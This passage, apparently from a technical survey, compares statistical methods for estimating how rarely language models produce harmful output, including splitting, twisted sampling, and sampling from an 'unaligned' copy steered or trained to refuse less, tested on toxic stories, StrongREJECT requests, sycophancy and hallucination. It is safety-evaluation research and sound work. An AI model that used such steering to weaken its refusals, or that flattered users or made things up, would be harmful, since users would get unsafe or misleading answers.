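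This argument holds for any bins, whether good, bad or random. They can even change at every checkpoint, as long as the program chooses them and the number of places using only the text generated so far. Aristoff (2016), in *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling*, proved a more general version that doesn't need bins. It requires only that each copy's weight equal its parent's weight divided by the expected number of copies, and that every prefix have some chance of survival.

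Zhang and colleagues showed that weighted ensemble also works for processes with memory, because the program copies a trajectory's whole history. They tested this on a random walk that avoids places it has already visited, so each move depends on the entire path. The estimated probability of reaching the right-hand wall first was 10.865% with weighted ensemble and 10.854% with direct simulation, a difference within the statistical error. In another test, the program chose the number of bins at random before every round of copying, and the results still agreed with those from fixed bins.

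### Where the error comes from

The bins do affect how much the estimate varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues derive the variance as a sum over the checkpoints of two terms:

variance = Σ E[ Σ_i w_i² U_i ] + Σ E[ Σ_b (W_b² / n_b) V_b ].

Here E is the average over runs, i labels the prefixes, b labels the bins, and V_b is the variance of the committor among the prefixes in bin b. As with the levels in ordinary splitting, a bin's term is zero if all its prefixes have the same committor. In the example, the hedging and complying prefixes share a bin but have very different committors, so V_b is 0.03 and the bin adds 0.04² / 4 × 0.03 = 0.000012. Putting them in separate bins would remove this error.

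U_i is the variance of the committor that prefix i will have at the next checkpoint. It measures how much the text generated before then can change the answer's probability of failure. Each prefix's weight is squared, so a few heavily weighted prefixes can dominate the error.

Suppose the answers in the example end at the next checkpoint. Each refusal now has a weight of 0.24, so if one turned harmful, the estimate would jump to at least 0.24, although the true value is below 0.01. Such an outcome is unlikely, but it accounts for 0.00023 of the total variance of about 0.00029. Most of the error therefore comes from the prefixes that look safe, because the program kept only four of them to represent 96% of the probability.

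Liu and colleagues also derive the best way to divide the places, which is to give each bin a share proportional to its total weight times the standard deviation of the next-checkpoint committor within it. In the example, the refusals would get about 65% of the places, or five of the eight. The equal division has a variance only about 9% above the minimum. Dividing the places in proportion to weight, which is close to what direct sampling does, would roughly triple the variance.

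*An ergodic theorem for the weighted ensemble method* (2019) states the general condition for an advantage. Weighted ensemble beats direct sampling if it reduces the variance from the random dynamics by more than the copying adds. Liu and colleagues express the comparison as a gain, the number of direct samples that would give the same precision as one sample from weighted ensemble:

gain = p(1 − p) / (N × variance between runs).

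A gain below 1 means that direct sampling would have been better.

### The toxic-story test

The rarest failures in the experiments come from TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes simple children's stories. The main prompt begins with a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in her living room and tries to open it. A toxicity classifier judges the stories. Liu and colleagues first sampled 1,048,576 stories directly, which gave a reference failure probability of 1.24 × 10^-5. They then ran weighted ensemble with 14,336 stories per run and 40 random seeds.

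They compared several ways of choosing the bins. The simplest used the judge's score of the unfinished story. The hybrid versions first used k-means clustering to group prefixes with similar activations, then switched to the judge's score at the eighth checkpoint.

| Basis for the bins | Mean estimate (× 10^-5) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10^-5) | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
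| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then judge's score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then judge's score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over all tokens, then judge's score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Random bins gave a much worse estimate than direct sampling because the copying added error without directing effort toward promising prefixes. The judge's score also did worse than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the score detects toxicity instead of predicting it, so it gives similar values early in a story to prefixes with very different chances of becoming toxic. Activations carry some information about where the story is going, and using them for the early checkpoints made splitting better than direct sampling instead of worse.

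With the judge's score alone, 97.3% of the finished stories were toxic, but the probability estimate was poor. Copies share the beginning of their story, so thousands of toxic endings can come from a few openings, and the estimate then depends heavily on which openings the run found. A high share of failures is useful for collecting examples to study, but it doesn't show that the estimate is precise.

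Even the best version was imprecise. Its standard deviation was 2.00 × 10^-5, about 1.6 times the reference probability, so a single run gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Direct sampling with the same number of stories would have a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10^-5 and would find no failure in about 84% of runs. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 260 runs of the best version, or 3.7 million stories, compared with 8 million for direct sampling. That saves about half the work, far less than the factor of 5,000 expected from ideal splitting for a one-in-a-million event.

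Liu and colleagues report much smaller "relative errors", such as 4.2% for the version with the highest gain and 1.0% for the runner-up. These are the differences between the mean of all the runs and the reference, not the variation among runs. The mean of 40 runs with this spread has a standard error of about 25% of the true value. The reference rests on about 13 toxic stories, so it has a standard error of about 28%. Agreement to within a few percent is therefore partly luck, and the relative errors cannot be used to rank the methods. The mean for the judge's score was 50% too high, but this is also within its statistical error.

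The gain is a better measure because it uses the spread. The best version has a higher gain than two rival methods that change the model's token probabilities: twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues. Their reported spreads give gains of about 0.5 and 0.6 under the same formula. But a variance estimated from 40 runs is uncertain, especially when a rare run with a heavily weighted toxic story can raise it sharply. The percentages of runs with an estimate of zero also fit 34 runs better than 40, which suggests that some runs are missing from the weighted-ensemble figures.

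### How the layer and switch point were chosen

The gain of 2.16 comes from one of many combinations of layer, averaging method and switch point. Liu and colleagues tried a range of these combinations on several story prompts and selected some for the main comparison. For another prompt, they selected versions that include layers 1 and 2 with a switch at checkpoint 12. If they chose them using the same runs that produced the reported figures, the best gains are likely to be too high, because the highest result in such a comparison is usually high partly by chance.

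A researcher with a new prompt has no reference probability to guide the choice of layer and switch point. The spread between runs can be measured without one, but choosing the settings with the smallest spread is risky, because runs that all missed an important route to failure may agree closely. It is safer to choose the settings on one set of prompts and then measure the gain on another.

Liu and colleagues found that averaging the final layer's activations over all generated tokens worked comparatively reliably across the story prompts, and they used this rule for larger models and a different task.

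### Harmful requests to Llama

In the second test, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They used five seeds, with 1,024 answers per run, and took the reference from 10,000 direct samples. The last column of the table shows the gain that the formula gives for the reported figures, assuming that each topic is a single prompt and that the reported spread is the standard deviation between runs.

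| Topic | Reference probability | Hybrid weighted ensemble | Reported relative error | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0223 ± 0.0052 | 13.9% | 0.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0319 ± 0.0076 | 15.8% | 0.6 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0031 ± 0.0007 | 25.6% | 5.3 |

These failures are not very rare. Direct sampling with 1,024 answers would find about 27 failures for disinformation, 39 for hate and harassment, and between two and three for illegal goods. For the first two topics, the calculation gives weighted ensemble no advantage over direct sampling. Weighted ensemble also barely changed how often the model failed. In its runs, 2.9% of the disinformation answers were harmful, as were 2.3% of the hate and harassment answers, which is below the model's normal rate for that topic.

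The gain for illegal goods looks substantial, but five runs are too few to estimate a variance reliably. If the estimates were normally distributed, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 15. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information, suggests a loss instead. It averaged 1.6 harmful answers per run, fewer than direct sampling would be expected to find.

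The hybrid version came closer to the reference on all three topics than the judge's score alone or either of the two other methods. It also took less time than those two methods because it needs no training. The comparison supports weighted ensemble as an alternative to them at this budget, but it doesn't show that any of these methods is better than direct sampling for failures this common.

For disinformation, the version that used only the judge's score averaged 0.0177 (standard deviation 0.0041), two standard deviations below the reference value. This shortfall may be another case of the apparent bias seen in molecular simulations.

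### Widening the definition of failure

Developers sometimes decide after a test that more kinds of answer should count as harmful. With weighted ensemble, a researcher can judge the old answers again and add up the weights of those that now count as harmful. Liu and colleagues tested this with a story about a rhinoceros. They set up each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold without generating new stories.

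| Threshold | Direct sampling (reference) | Hybrid weighted ensemble (layer 4) | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 × 10^-5 | 4.23 × 10^-5 | 4.72 × 10^-5 | 4.53 × 10^-5 |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10^-5 | 6.77 × 10^-5 | 5.53 × 10^-5 | 5.25 × 10^-5 |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10^-4 | 1.21 × 10^-4 | 7.65 × 10^-5 | 7.79 × 10^-5 |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10^-4 | 2.85 × 10^-4 | 1.13 × 10^-4 | 1.21 × 10^-4 |

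At the lowest threshold, the rival methods found only about 40% of the failure probability. They had learned to produce stories that met the original definition and seldom produced the milder ones the new definition added. In the extreme case, a proposal that matches the original failures perfectly gives all other stories zero probability, so reweighting cannot recover them.

This is useful for anyone who expects to revise a safety policy. However, the test was mild because the new failures were less toxic versions of the old ones, and bins that help find very toxic stories are likely to help find moderately toxic ones too. If the new definition added an unrelated kind of harm, the estimate would still be right on average, but it could be noisier than one from direct sampling because the old bins might have directed little effort toward that harm. The competing methods could also be retrained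 for the new definition, but this would require new samples.

### Choosing checkpoints, bins and the number of answers

If the checkpoints are far apart, an answer can go from harmless to almost certainly harmful before the program can copy it. If they are very close together, the committor hardly changes between them, and each extra round adds copying error and another set of prefixes to score. *Molecular mechanism of proton-coupled ligand translocation by the bacterial efflux pump EmrE*, a study of a molecule passing through a protein, used bins small enough for the molecule to reach a neighbouring one within a single 10-picosecond interval between checkpoints.

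The position of the first checkpoint limits the gain from splitting. All the answers start from the same prompt, so no choice of bins can reduce the variance that arises before the first checkpoint. In the small token tree, the first token accounts for about a quarter of the variance of a complete answer. If the first checkpoint comes after one token, the gain cannot exceed about four, however good the later bins are. A later first checkpoint would lower this limit.

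Chemists often use weighted ensemble to estimate a reaction rate, returning each trajectory to A when it reaches B. Aristoff and colleagues point out that the best bins for this use group states by the average time remaining to reach B, rather than by the committor. Each answer is a single attempt, so the committor remains the right quantity for text.

Bins based on a plausible but wrong measure can be worse than no bins. Aristoff and colleagues showed this on a two-dimensional landscape with a crossing rate of about 10^-6. Binning by distance from the target did worse than direct simulation, regardless of the number of bins. Binning by the expected time to reach the target gave a modest gain with five bins and reduced the variance by a factor of roughly 300 with 40 bins.

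Clustering activations carries a similar risk. K-means groups prefixes by whatever differs most between them, which may be the characters or the plot rather than the chance of a toxic ending. A probe trained to predict the outcome could provide more relevant bins, but the method would then require training. For a closed model, Liu and colleagues suggest using the judge's score or the activations of a separate text model instead.

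Smaller bins make the committors within each bin more alike. But if every bin gets the same number of places, smaller bins can also shift effort to the wrong prefixes. If the program sorted refusals into seven bins by topic and left all the promising answers in one, those answers would get only an eighth of the places. *Optimizing weighted ensemble sampling of steady states* (2018) therefore chooses the bins to limit the copying error and, separately, the number of places in each bin to limit the error from the dynamics. The researchers who studied the EmrE protein started with 33 bins, put more simulations where they expected energy barriers, and adjusted the numbers as they saw where the molecule got stuck.

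The program can only copy a promising prefix that the model has already written, so a run with few answers can easily miss a rare opening that leads to most of the failures. A single large run is more likely to contain that opening, but its answers are not independent, so measuring the spread directly requires several runs. Dividing the work into smaller runs lost little efficiency in the example of Aristoff and colleagues, where 1,000 trajectories with the better bins were almost as efficient per trajectory as 10,000.

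**When to switch scores.** The judge's score becomes useful once the text contains enough for the judge to assess, which depends on the prompt and the kind of failure. A request for instructions may get a clear refusal or agreement in the first sentence, while a story can take several paragraphs to turn toxic. The switch doesn't bias the estimate, so a researcher can try different switch points in small pilot runs, then fix one before the final runs.

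## Sampling from a model changed to fail more often

Splitting depends on the model writing a promising opening by itself. The alternative is to change the token probabilities so that rare openings become common, and then correct for the change with importance sampling.

The ideal change makes the model sample from its original distribution conditioned on failure, so every answer gets the same weight. Real changes only approximate this, so the weights vary, and for long answers they can vary enormously.

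### How small differences multiply

The weight of an answer is the product, over its tokens, of each token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. If an answer has 200 tokens and each is 5% more likely under the original model, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If each token is instead less likely by the same factor, the weight is about 1/17,000. The first answer therefore counts about 300 million times as much as the second, even though the two models' probabilities differ by only about 5% at each token.

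Usually some ratios are above 1 and others are below 1, so they partly cancel when multiplied. Their average under the proposal is 1 at every step, as long as the proposal can produce every token that the original can. If their standard deviation is s at each step, the average squared weight after 200 tokens is (1 + s²)^200. Dividing the number of answers by this figure gives the approximate effective sample size.

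| Standard deviation of the token ratio | Average squared weight | Effective size of a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 6,070 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 1,370 |
| 20% | 2,550 | 4 |
| 30% | 3.1 × 10^7 | far below 1 |

A factor that all failures share does no harm, because the purpose of the change is to make them all more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two effects. Let f be the share of the proposal's answers that are failures, and let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. The variance of an estimate from N answers, as a fraction of p², is

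relative variance = [(1 − f)/f + D/f] / N.

The first term is large when the proposal rarely fails, and the second is large when it favours some failures over others. With the same number of answers, a proposal beats direct sampling if (1 + D)/f is smaller than 1/p. A mediocre proposal can therefore be worthwhile for very rare failures but wasteful for moderately rare ones. Suppose half the answers fail and 1 + D is 2,550, as in the third row of the table. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 510,000 answers. Direct sampling would need 10^8 for a failure with a probability of one in a million, but only 100,000 for one in a thousand.

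The weights in a sample don't show what the sample has missed. In the small token tree, 18% of the failures begin with "Sorry". If a proposal starts only one answer in 10,000 with "Sorry", a run of 500 answers will contain none of them 95% of the time. The estimate will then be about 0.0082 instead of 0.010, even though the observed weights may be steady. If answers beginning with "Sorry" made up 90% of the failures, the estimate would usually be ten times too low and look just as reliable.

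### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

One way to control the weights is to act on them while the model is still writing. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo does this by combining importance sampling with the copying and dropping used in splitting. It needs a twist function ψ(x), which rates how promising each prefix is:

1. Start N empty answers.
2. Extend each by one or more tokens, using either the original model or a proposal.
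3. Give each new prefix a weight equal to the probability ratio for the new tokens, times ψ(new prefix)/ψ(old prefix).
4. Record the average weight, then draw N prefixes with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete. At the last step, use the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, in place of ψ for the finished answer.

The estimate is ψ(prompt) times the product of the recorded averages. For a yes/no failure, the best twist is the prefix committor. If the twist is the exact committor and the original model writes the tokens, the weights after the first token of the small tree are 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 for "Sorry", 1.5 for "Well" and 35 for "Sure". Copying in proportion to these weights gives the three tokens average shares of 18%, 12% and 70%, the same as in the conditioned process.

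Even with a perfect twist, some noise remains if the original model writes the tokens. For example, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 answers begins with "Sure". Using the twist to change the token probabilities as well solves this. If the proposal draws each next token v with probability p(v | x) q(xv)/q(x), every weight is 1 and the copying step is unnecessary.

An inaccurate twist still gives an estimate that is right on average. If ψ is ten times too low for some prefix, the program keeps too few copies of it, but the weight of each surviving copy is multiplied by ten later, when the twist becomes accurate again or the finished output is judged. However, the program may drop every copy before this correction happens.

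Zhao and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, mainly to steer them toward answers that score highly on a measure of quality. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, they train the twist by contrasting examples, which for a yes/no failure requires examples of the failure. The circularity objection therefore applies in practice too.

Results for rare failures have been poor so far. Liu and colleagues tested a learned twist on a story prompt about two friends, Ben and Tom, for which direct sampling gave a toxicity probability of 9.06 × 10^-5. With the twist, about 87% of the stories were toxic, so the steering worked. But the estimates of the original probability averaged 1.54 × 10^-4 with a standard deviation of 5.23 × 10^-4 between runs, and 7.5% of the runs returned zero. If each run used 14,336 stories, as in the main test, direct sampling would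 have had a standard deviation of only 8.0 × 10^-5. The gain, as defined in the previous section, would then be about 0.02, meaning that the steered process would need more than 40 times as many stories as direct sampling for the same precision.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports a second test with a hand-made twist, in which the failure was the appearance of a particular rare token. At each prefix, the program followed 20 trial continuations for two tokens and measured how probable the target token became. Over ten events with probabilities between 10^-6 and 10^-9, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, because repeated copying left only a few distinct prefixes. Zhao and colleagues use a learned twist, so this result is only weak evidence about their version.

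A multilevel version could relieve the shortage of training examples if the judge gives graded scores. The researcher first sets a threshold that one answer in ten exceeds, and learns a twist for exceeding it. Sampling with this twist produces answers that exceed a higher threshold, and the researcher uses them to train the next twist. Six levels, each passed by a tenth of the answers that reach it, lead to an event with a probability of one in a million, and every level has positive examples. This works only if severe failures resemble exaggerated mild ones, because an answer that goes straight from a polite refusal to dangerous instructions has no intermediate levels.

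### An unsafe copy as the proposal

Twisting needs a function that rates prefixes. Angell and colleagues avoid needing one by sampling from a less safe copy of the model. They shift the copy's internal activations so that it refuses less often, which requires examples of safe and unsafe text but no retraining. The copy writes the answers, and they weight each answer by comparing the copy's token probabilities with the original model's.

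A strong shift produces many failures, but often in words the original model would not use. Angell and colleagues bring the proposal closer to the original in two ways. They can blend the two models at each token, taking a share α of the probability from the original, which keeps every token ratio at or below 1/α. They can also switch to the original after a set number of tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. The two adjustments work best together. With α = 0.5, blending alone allows weights of up to 2^200 in a 200-token answer, but also switching to the original after ten tokens limits them to 2^10, or 1,024.

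Mixing the two models by whole answers would give a tighter limit on the weights. The original model would write a randomly chosen fraction α of the answers from start to finish, and the program would compute each weight from the complete answer's probability under the mixture. No weight could then exceed 1/α, whatever the answer's length, and the variance would be at most about 1/α times that of direct sampling. This limits how much worse than direct sampling the method can be, but does not by itself make it efficient.

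To choose the size of the shift, the blend and the handover point, Angell and colleagues generated answers with random settings. They then looked for the settings that gave the highest probability to the harmful ones, counting each answer by its weight. They did this for 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and used the resulting proposal for all 313. For each of the five models, this choice gave a smaller error than the other shifts they tried.

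They compared estimates from 1,000 answers per request from the proposal with estimates from 10,000 from the original model, and the two generally agreed. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 10^-4. If the failure probability is 10^-4, 500 answers sampled directly would include no failures about 95% of the time.

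The reference values are too rough to confirm this in detail. At a true probability of 10^-4, a reference run of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference was zero, so the remaining reference values at this true probability average about 1.6 × 10^-4, and even a perfect method would appear to underestimate. The comparison is more informative at 10^-3, where the reference is based on about ten failures and has an error of roughly 32%.

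No direct measurement is available to check estimates below 10^-4. For one request, the method estimated a failure probability of 5.0 × 10^-12 for Phi-4. This estimate could be correct, or it could be too low because the altered copy produced only failures that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the more natural ones that make up most of the true probability. Ten thousand harmless answers from Phi-4 would be consistent with both explanations.

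Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy, in which the model flatters or agrees with the user regardless of the facts, and hallucination, in which it makes things up. Users can get both kinds of bad answer without asking for anything harmful. For each trait, they put 20 leading questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Sampling from the altered copies did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

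These tests suit the method because a single direction in the activations strongly affects how often the model refuses or flatters. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, the method did somewhat worse than direct sampling. Building the proposal also requires the model's weights, so outside researchers who can use a model only through its provider can't use the method.

### Training the proposal

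Iterative Unalignment goes further and trains the copy's weights, separately for each failure. It is meant for failures so rare that the researcher has no examples of them. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a quantity S that the program can compute from the model's token probabilities even when no failure has occurred. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, S could be the probability the model assigns to a delete command. The judge still decides which finished answers count as failures.

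In each round the current proposal writes a batch of answers, and the program adjusts its weights to increase the average of

S − λK,

where K adds up the relative entropy between the proposal's token probabilities and the original's at every step. The multiplier λ sets the price of departing from the original. If it is too low, the proposal keeps producing a few versions of the failure and the estimate usually comes out far too small. If it is too high, the proposal hardly ever fails. The program raises λ when the effective sample size falls below a target and lowers it when there is room to spare. After training, it freezes the proposal and draws a fresh set of answers for the estimate.

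The variance formula gives a reason to penalise D directly, but D is hard to measure from the proposal's own answers. Its largest contributions come from failures that the proposal almost never writes, so a typical batch misses them and D looks small when it is large. Relative entropy, in the direction used here, depends mainly on answers that the proposal writes often, so the program can measure it reliably and use it to keep the proposal from concentrating too heavily on a few failures. However, this cannot restore a route to failure that S leaves out. It is therefore better for the surrogate to be too broad, which wastes some answers on harmless text, than too narrow, which leaves out failures that then carry enormous weights.

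*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tests the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In 246 of them, the "failure" is that a chosen token appears anywhere in the answer, and S is the average log-probability of that token over all positions. The rarest have probabilities of about 10^-9.

For GPT-2 events with 50-token answers and probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, about 1,100 answers from the trained proposal were typically enough to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, whereas direct sampling needs 92 million. Training a proposal takes another 38,400 answers. Including training, the calculation takes about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 25 days for direct sampling. The average speedup was more than 800-fold at each of the three answer lengths (10, 30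 and 50 tokens). With only 128 answers per estimate after training, estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than 10^-7 were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth in 95% of runs.

Events that require several tokens are harder. The table gives results for four such events in ten-token GPT-2 answers, using the same factor-of-ten standard. A gain below 1 means that training took more computation than it saved.

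| Tokens required | Probability | Direct answers needed | Proposal answers needed | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in this order | 1.03 × 10^-4 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "people", in any order | 5.05 × 10^-4 | 5,927 | 384 | 0.09 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.72 × 10^-6 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

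Allowing the words in any order makes the task harder because the proposal has to cover several kinds of failure at once instead of just one. A real failure, such as helping with fraud, can take far more forms than the six orders of three words. Model size may matter too. For single tokens in ten-token answers, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 answers while GPT-2 needed 350, possibly because Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times larger.

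Training the weights also worked better than training a fixed shift in the activations with the same surrogate and penalty, especially for longer answers and stricter accuracy requirements. This suggests that the simple shifts used by Angell and colleagues limit how well a proposal can imitate the conditioned process. But all these versions had an advantage in the token tests, because their surrogate specified the exact token to look for. When the researchers used a proposal trained for "connect" to estimate events that also allowed or required other tokens, the error grew with the mismatch.

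### Regrowing answers

Dorman and colleagues avoid products of token ratios altogether. They adapt transition path sampling, which chemists developed to collect reactive trajectories by repeatedly altering one they already have. The method needs a numerical score φ for finished answers, and it samples from a tilted distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to

p(answer) × e^(−λφ(answer)).

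A negative λ makes high scores more common. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is unknown. The program therefore changes one answer step by step:

1. Cut the current answer at a random token.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Compare the scores. Accept the new answer with probability e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)), or with certainty if that number exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old answer and count it again.

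This rule applies to answers of equal length. Their probabilities under the model cancel, so the program needs only a way to have the model continue a given text, not access to its weights or token probabilities.

In conference slides from July 2026, Dorman and colleagues illustrate the rule with sentences about the sky and a readability index that rises with the difficulty of the text. A new ending that raises the index from −3.86 to 2.26 is always accepted. The next ending lowers the index to 0.91 and is accepted with probability 0.87, which corresponds to λ = −0.1. At λ = −1, that probability would be 0.26. A stronger tilt pushes the text toward extreme scores but makes changes that move it away from them less likely to be accepted.

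To see how the program recovers the original probabilities, suppose that 90% of answers score 0, 9.99% score 1 and 0.01% score 2, and that the tilt multiplies an answer's probability by 30 for each point. About 23% of the tilted samples then score 0, 75% score 1 and 2.3% score 2. The program divides these shares by 1, 30 and 900 and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the original figures. The correction depends only on the score, so the program doesn't have to multiply 200 ratios together for a 200-token answer.

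One tilt is not enough to measure how rare very rare scores are. A strong tilt seldom produces ordinary answers, and without them the program cannot calculate how rare the extreme ones are. Dorman and colleagues therefore use ten strengths in each direction, plus ordinary answers without any tilt. A standard procedure from chemistry then finds the scaling constants that make all the runs consistent where their scores overlap. Each overlap gives one moderate ratio, as each level does in splitting, and together these ratios connect common scores to very rare ones.

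They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with 100-token continuations of a prompt about a rhinoceros. They used two scores, the readability index and the answer's log-probability. Regrowing produced about 8 million answers with roughly the same number of generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples. It reached parts of both score distributions where direct sampling found nothing, down to estimated probability densities several orders of magnitude lower. In the slides, they give the improvement over direct sampling as a factor of 10^8.

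The search also found an unexpected kind of failure. Stories with extremely high readability scores often consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model assigned a high probability to this repetition. Knowing about this failure would be useful to a developer even if the estimated frequency were wrong by a factor of ten.

The drawback of the simple weights is that successive answers resemble one another. In a 100-token answer, a random cut changes any of the first five tokens only about 5% of the time. When it does, the model rewrites almost everything that made the score extreme, so the program usually rejects the result. Chemists can regrow a molecular trajectory both backward and forward from the cut, but ordinary language models write only forward. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that fill in missing text between a given beginning and end. They also found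 that strongly tilted runs could get stuck on a single repetitive story, and they suggest letting runs with different tilts exchange answers so that a stuck run can restart from a more ordinary text.

Random changes can also turn the duplicates that splitting creates into distinct samples. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), adaptive splitting alters the copies with random moves that keep them above the current level. Its samples are lists of real numbers, so the moves can follow the gradient of the score. For text, the program could regenerate the endings of copied answers and accept only those that keep the answer above the level, though the early tokens would still change very slowly.

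### A disagreement about very rare events

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports a much less favourable result for regrowing. Its test used GPT-2, ten-token answers and five token events with known probabilities. The regrowing runs received about 1.4 times the computing time of Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Target token | Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Regrowing |
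|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.16 × 10^-4 | 6.19 × 10^-4 | 6.00 × 10^-4 |
| "atten" | 1.15 × 10^-5 | 7.48 × 10^-6 | 7.40 × 10^-6 |
| "iminary" | 1.78 × 10^-6 | 2.42 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| "sembly" | 1.18 × 10^-7 | 9.35 × 10^-8 | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.44 × 10^-8 | 1.29 × 10^-8 | 0 |

Regrowing found no answers containing any of the last three tokens. The runs covered 128,000 answers in all, and the same number of direct samples would contain "iminary" only 0.23 times on average. This result therefore doesn't show that regrowing is worse than direct sampling, but it does show that regrowing didn't make these events common. With Iterative Unalignment, the target token appeared in 17% to 62% of answers.

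The kind of event probably explains much of the difference. A story can become harder to read in small steps, and the program can keep each step and build on it, but a token is either present or absent. Dorman and colleagues warn that tilting toward a yes/no outcome does not work and recommend a smoother substitute. The test therefore rewarded answers in which the target token was more probable, but the original model still had to draw the token by chance when it wrote the new ending. If the token's probability stays near 10^-8 after every plausible prefix, no sequence of small steps leads to it. Iterative Unalignment, by contrast, changes the probability of the token itself.

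Each regrowing run also made fewer steps at each tilt, 1,219 compared with 40,000 in the experiment of Dorman and colleagues. All five events used the same ten tilts, although Dorman and colleagues say that the right strengths depend on the problem and usually have to be found by experiment. With more steps and better tilts, the runs might have reached "iminary", but they seem unlikely to have reached "soDeliveryDate".

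The two groups also checked their results against different references. Dorman and colleagues compared theirs with 4.2 million direct samples, which cannot confirm probabilities much below 10^-6. For smaller probabilities, they relied on internal checks, such as whether the estimates changed when they doubled the number of steps. Some estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they expected them to be correct only to an order of magnitude. The claimed factor of 10^8 is for a region where there are no direct samples.

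The token events have accurate reference values because their probabilities can be measured without waiting for the token to appear. At each position before the target token first appears, the program records the probability the model gives it, then adds these probabilities up. The average of the sums over ordinary answers equals the probability of the event. Each answer contributes a little, even if the token never appears, so about a million answers gave an error of 0.74% for an event with a probability of 4 × 10^-9. Direct sampling would need about 10^11 answers to reach an error of 10% for an event with a probability of 10^-9.

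This makes the evidence against regrowing at extreme rarities stronger than the evidence for it. But the evidence against it comes from single estimates of five artificial events. A harmful answer may build up gradually over many tokens, as an unreadable story does, and the readability test may be more relevant to such a failure.

### Extrapolating from common failures

Logit path extrapolation uses a less safe copy of the model but needs neither weights nor a committor. It relies on a series of models between the original and the copy. For every possible next token, the program blends the scores from which the two models compute their probabilities:

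blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × copy's score.

The researcher measures the failure rate directly at values of α where failures are common, plots its logarithm against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1, the original model.

When the model makes a single choice between a harmful and a safe token, blending the scores makes the log odds of failure change linearly with α. Small odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the line is nearly straight where failures are rare. Suppose the copy fails half the time and the original once in a million. The failure rate is then about 3.1% at α = 0.25 and 0.1% at α = 0.5, and a straight line through the logarithms of these two rates predicts 1.06 × 10^-6 for the original. Collecting about ten failures at each point takes about 10,300 answers in total and gives a prediction with an error of about a factor of three.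 Direct sampling would need ten million answers to find ten failures.

With longer answers and many ways to fail, the line may not be straight. Suppose the original model also has a second route to failure, with a probability of 10^-5, and the alteration doesn't change that probability. At α = 0.5 this route adds only about 1% to the failure rate, so the line still predicts about 10^-6, although the true probability is now 1.1 × 10^-5. Importance sampling from the same copy could also miss the second route, but a large enough sample would eventually correct the estimate, whereas more answers at the same values of α would only make the extrapolation more precise around the wrong number. The line begins to bend visibly near α = 0.75, where about one answer in 24,000 fails, and measuring that bend reliably would take more than a million answers.

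## When the failure is decided in one or two tokens

Splitting needs intermediate states, which in a language model are partial answers that haven't failed yet but are more likely to fail than the others. Molecular reactions have many intermediate states because a simulation moves each atom only slightly at every step, so the committor changes little from one configuration to the next. But a single token can take a text from almost certainly safe to almost certainly harmful.

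### Two failures with the same probability

Suppose a failure has a probability of 10^-5. In one case, the answer has to take five steps toward harm, such as five sentences that each go a little further. Each step has a probability of 0.1, and the answer stays safe if it misses any of them, so the committor rises tenfold with each step, from 10^-5 to 1. In the other case, a single token with a probability of 10^-5 decides the outcome, so the committor stays at 10^-5 until that token and then becomes 1 or 0.

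Direct sampling takes 10^7 answers to reach a 10% error in either case. For splitting, the two are very different. If a step multiplies the committor by r when it succeeds and otherwise ends the attempt, it succeeds with probability 1/r. When N copies attempt each step, the relative variance of the estimate is approximately

[(r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 1) + …] / N.

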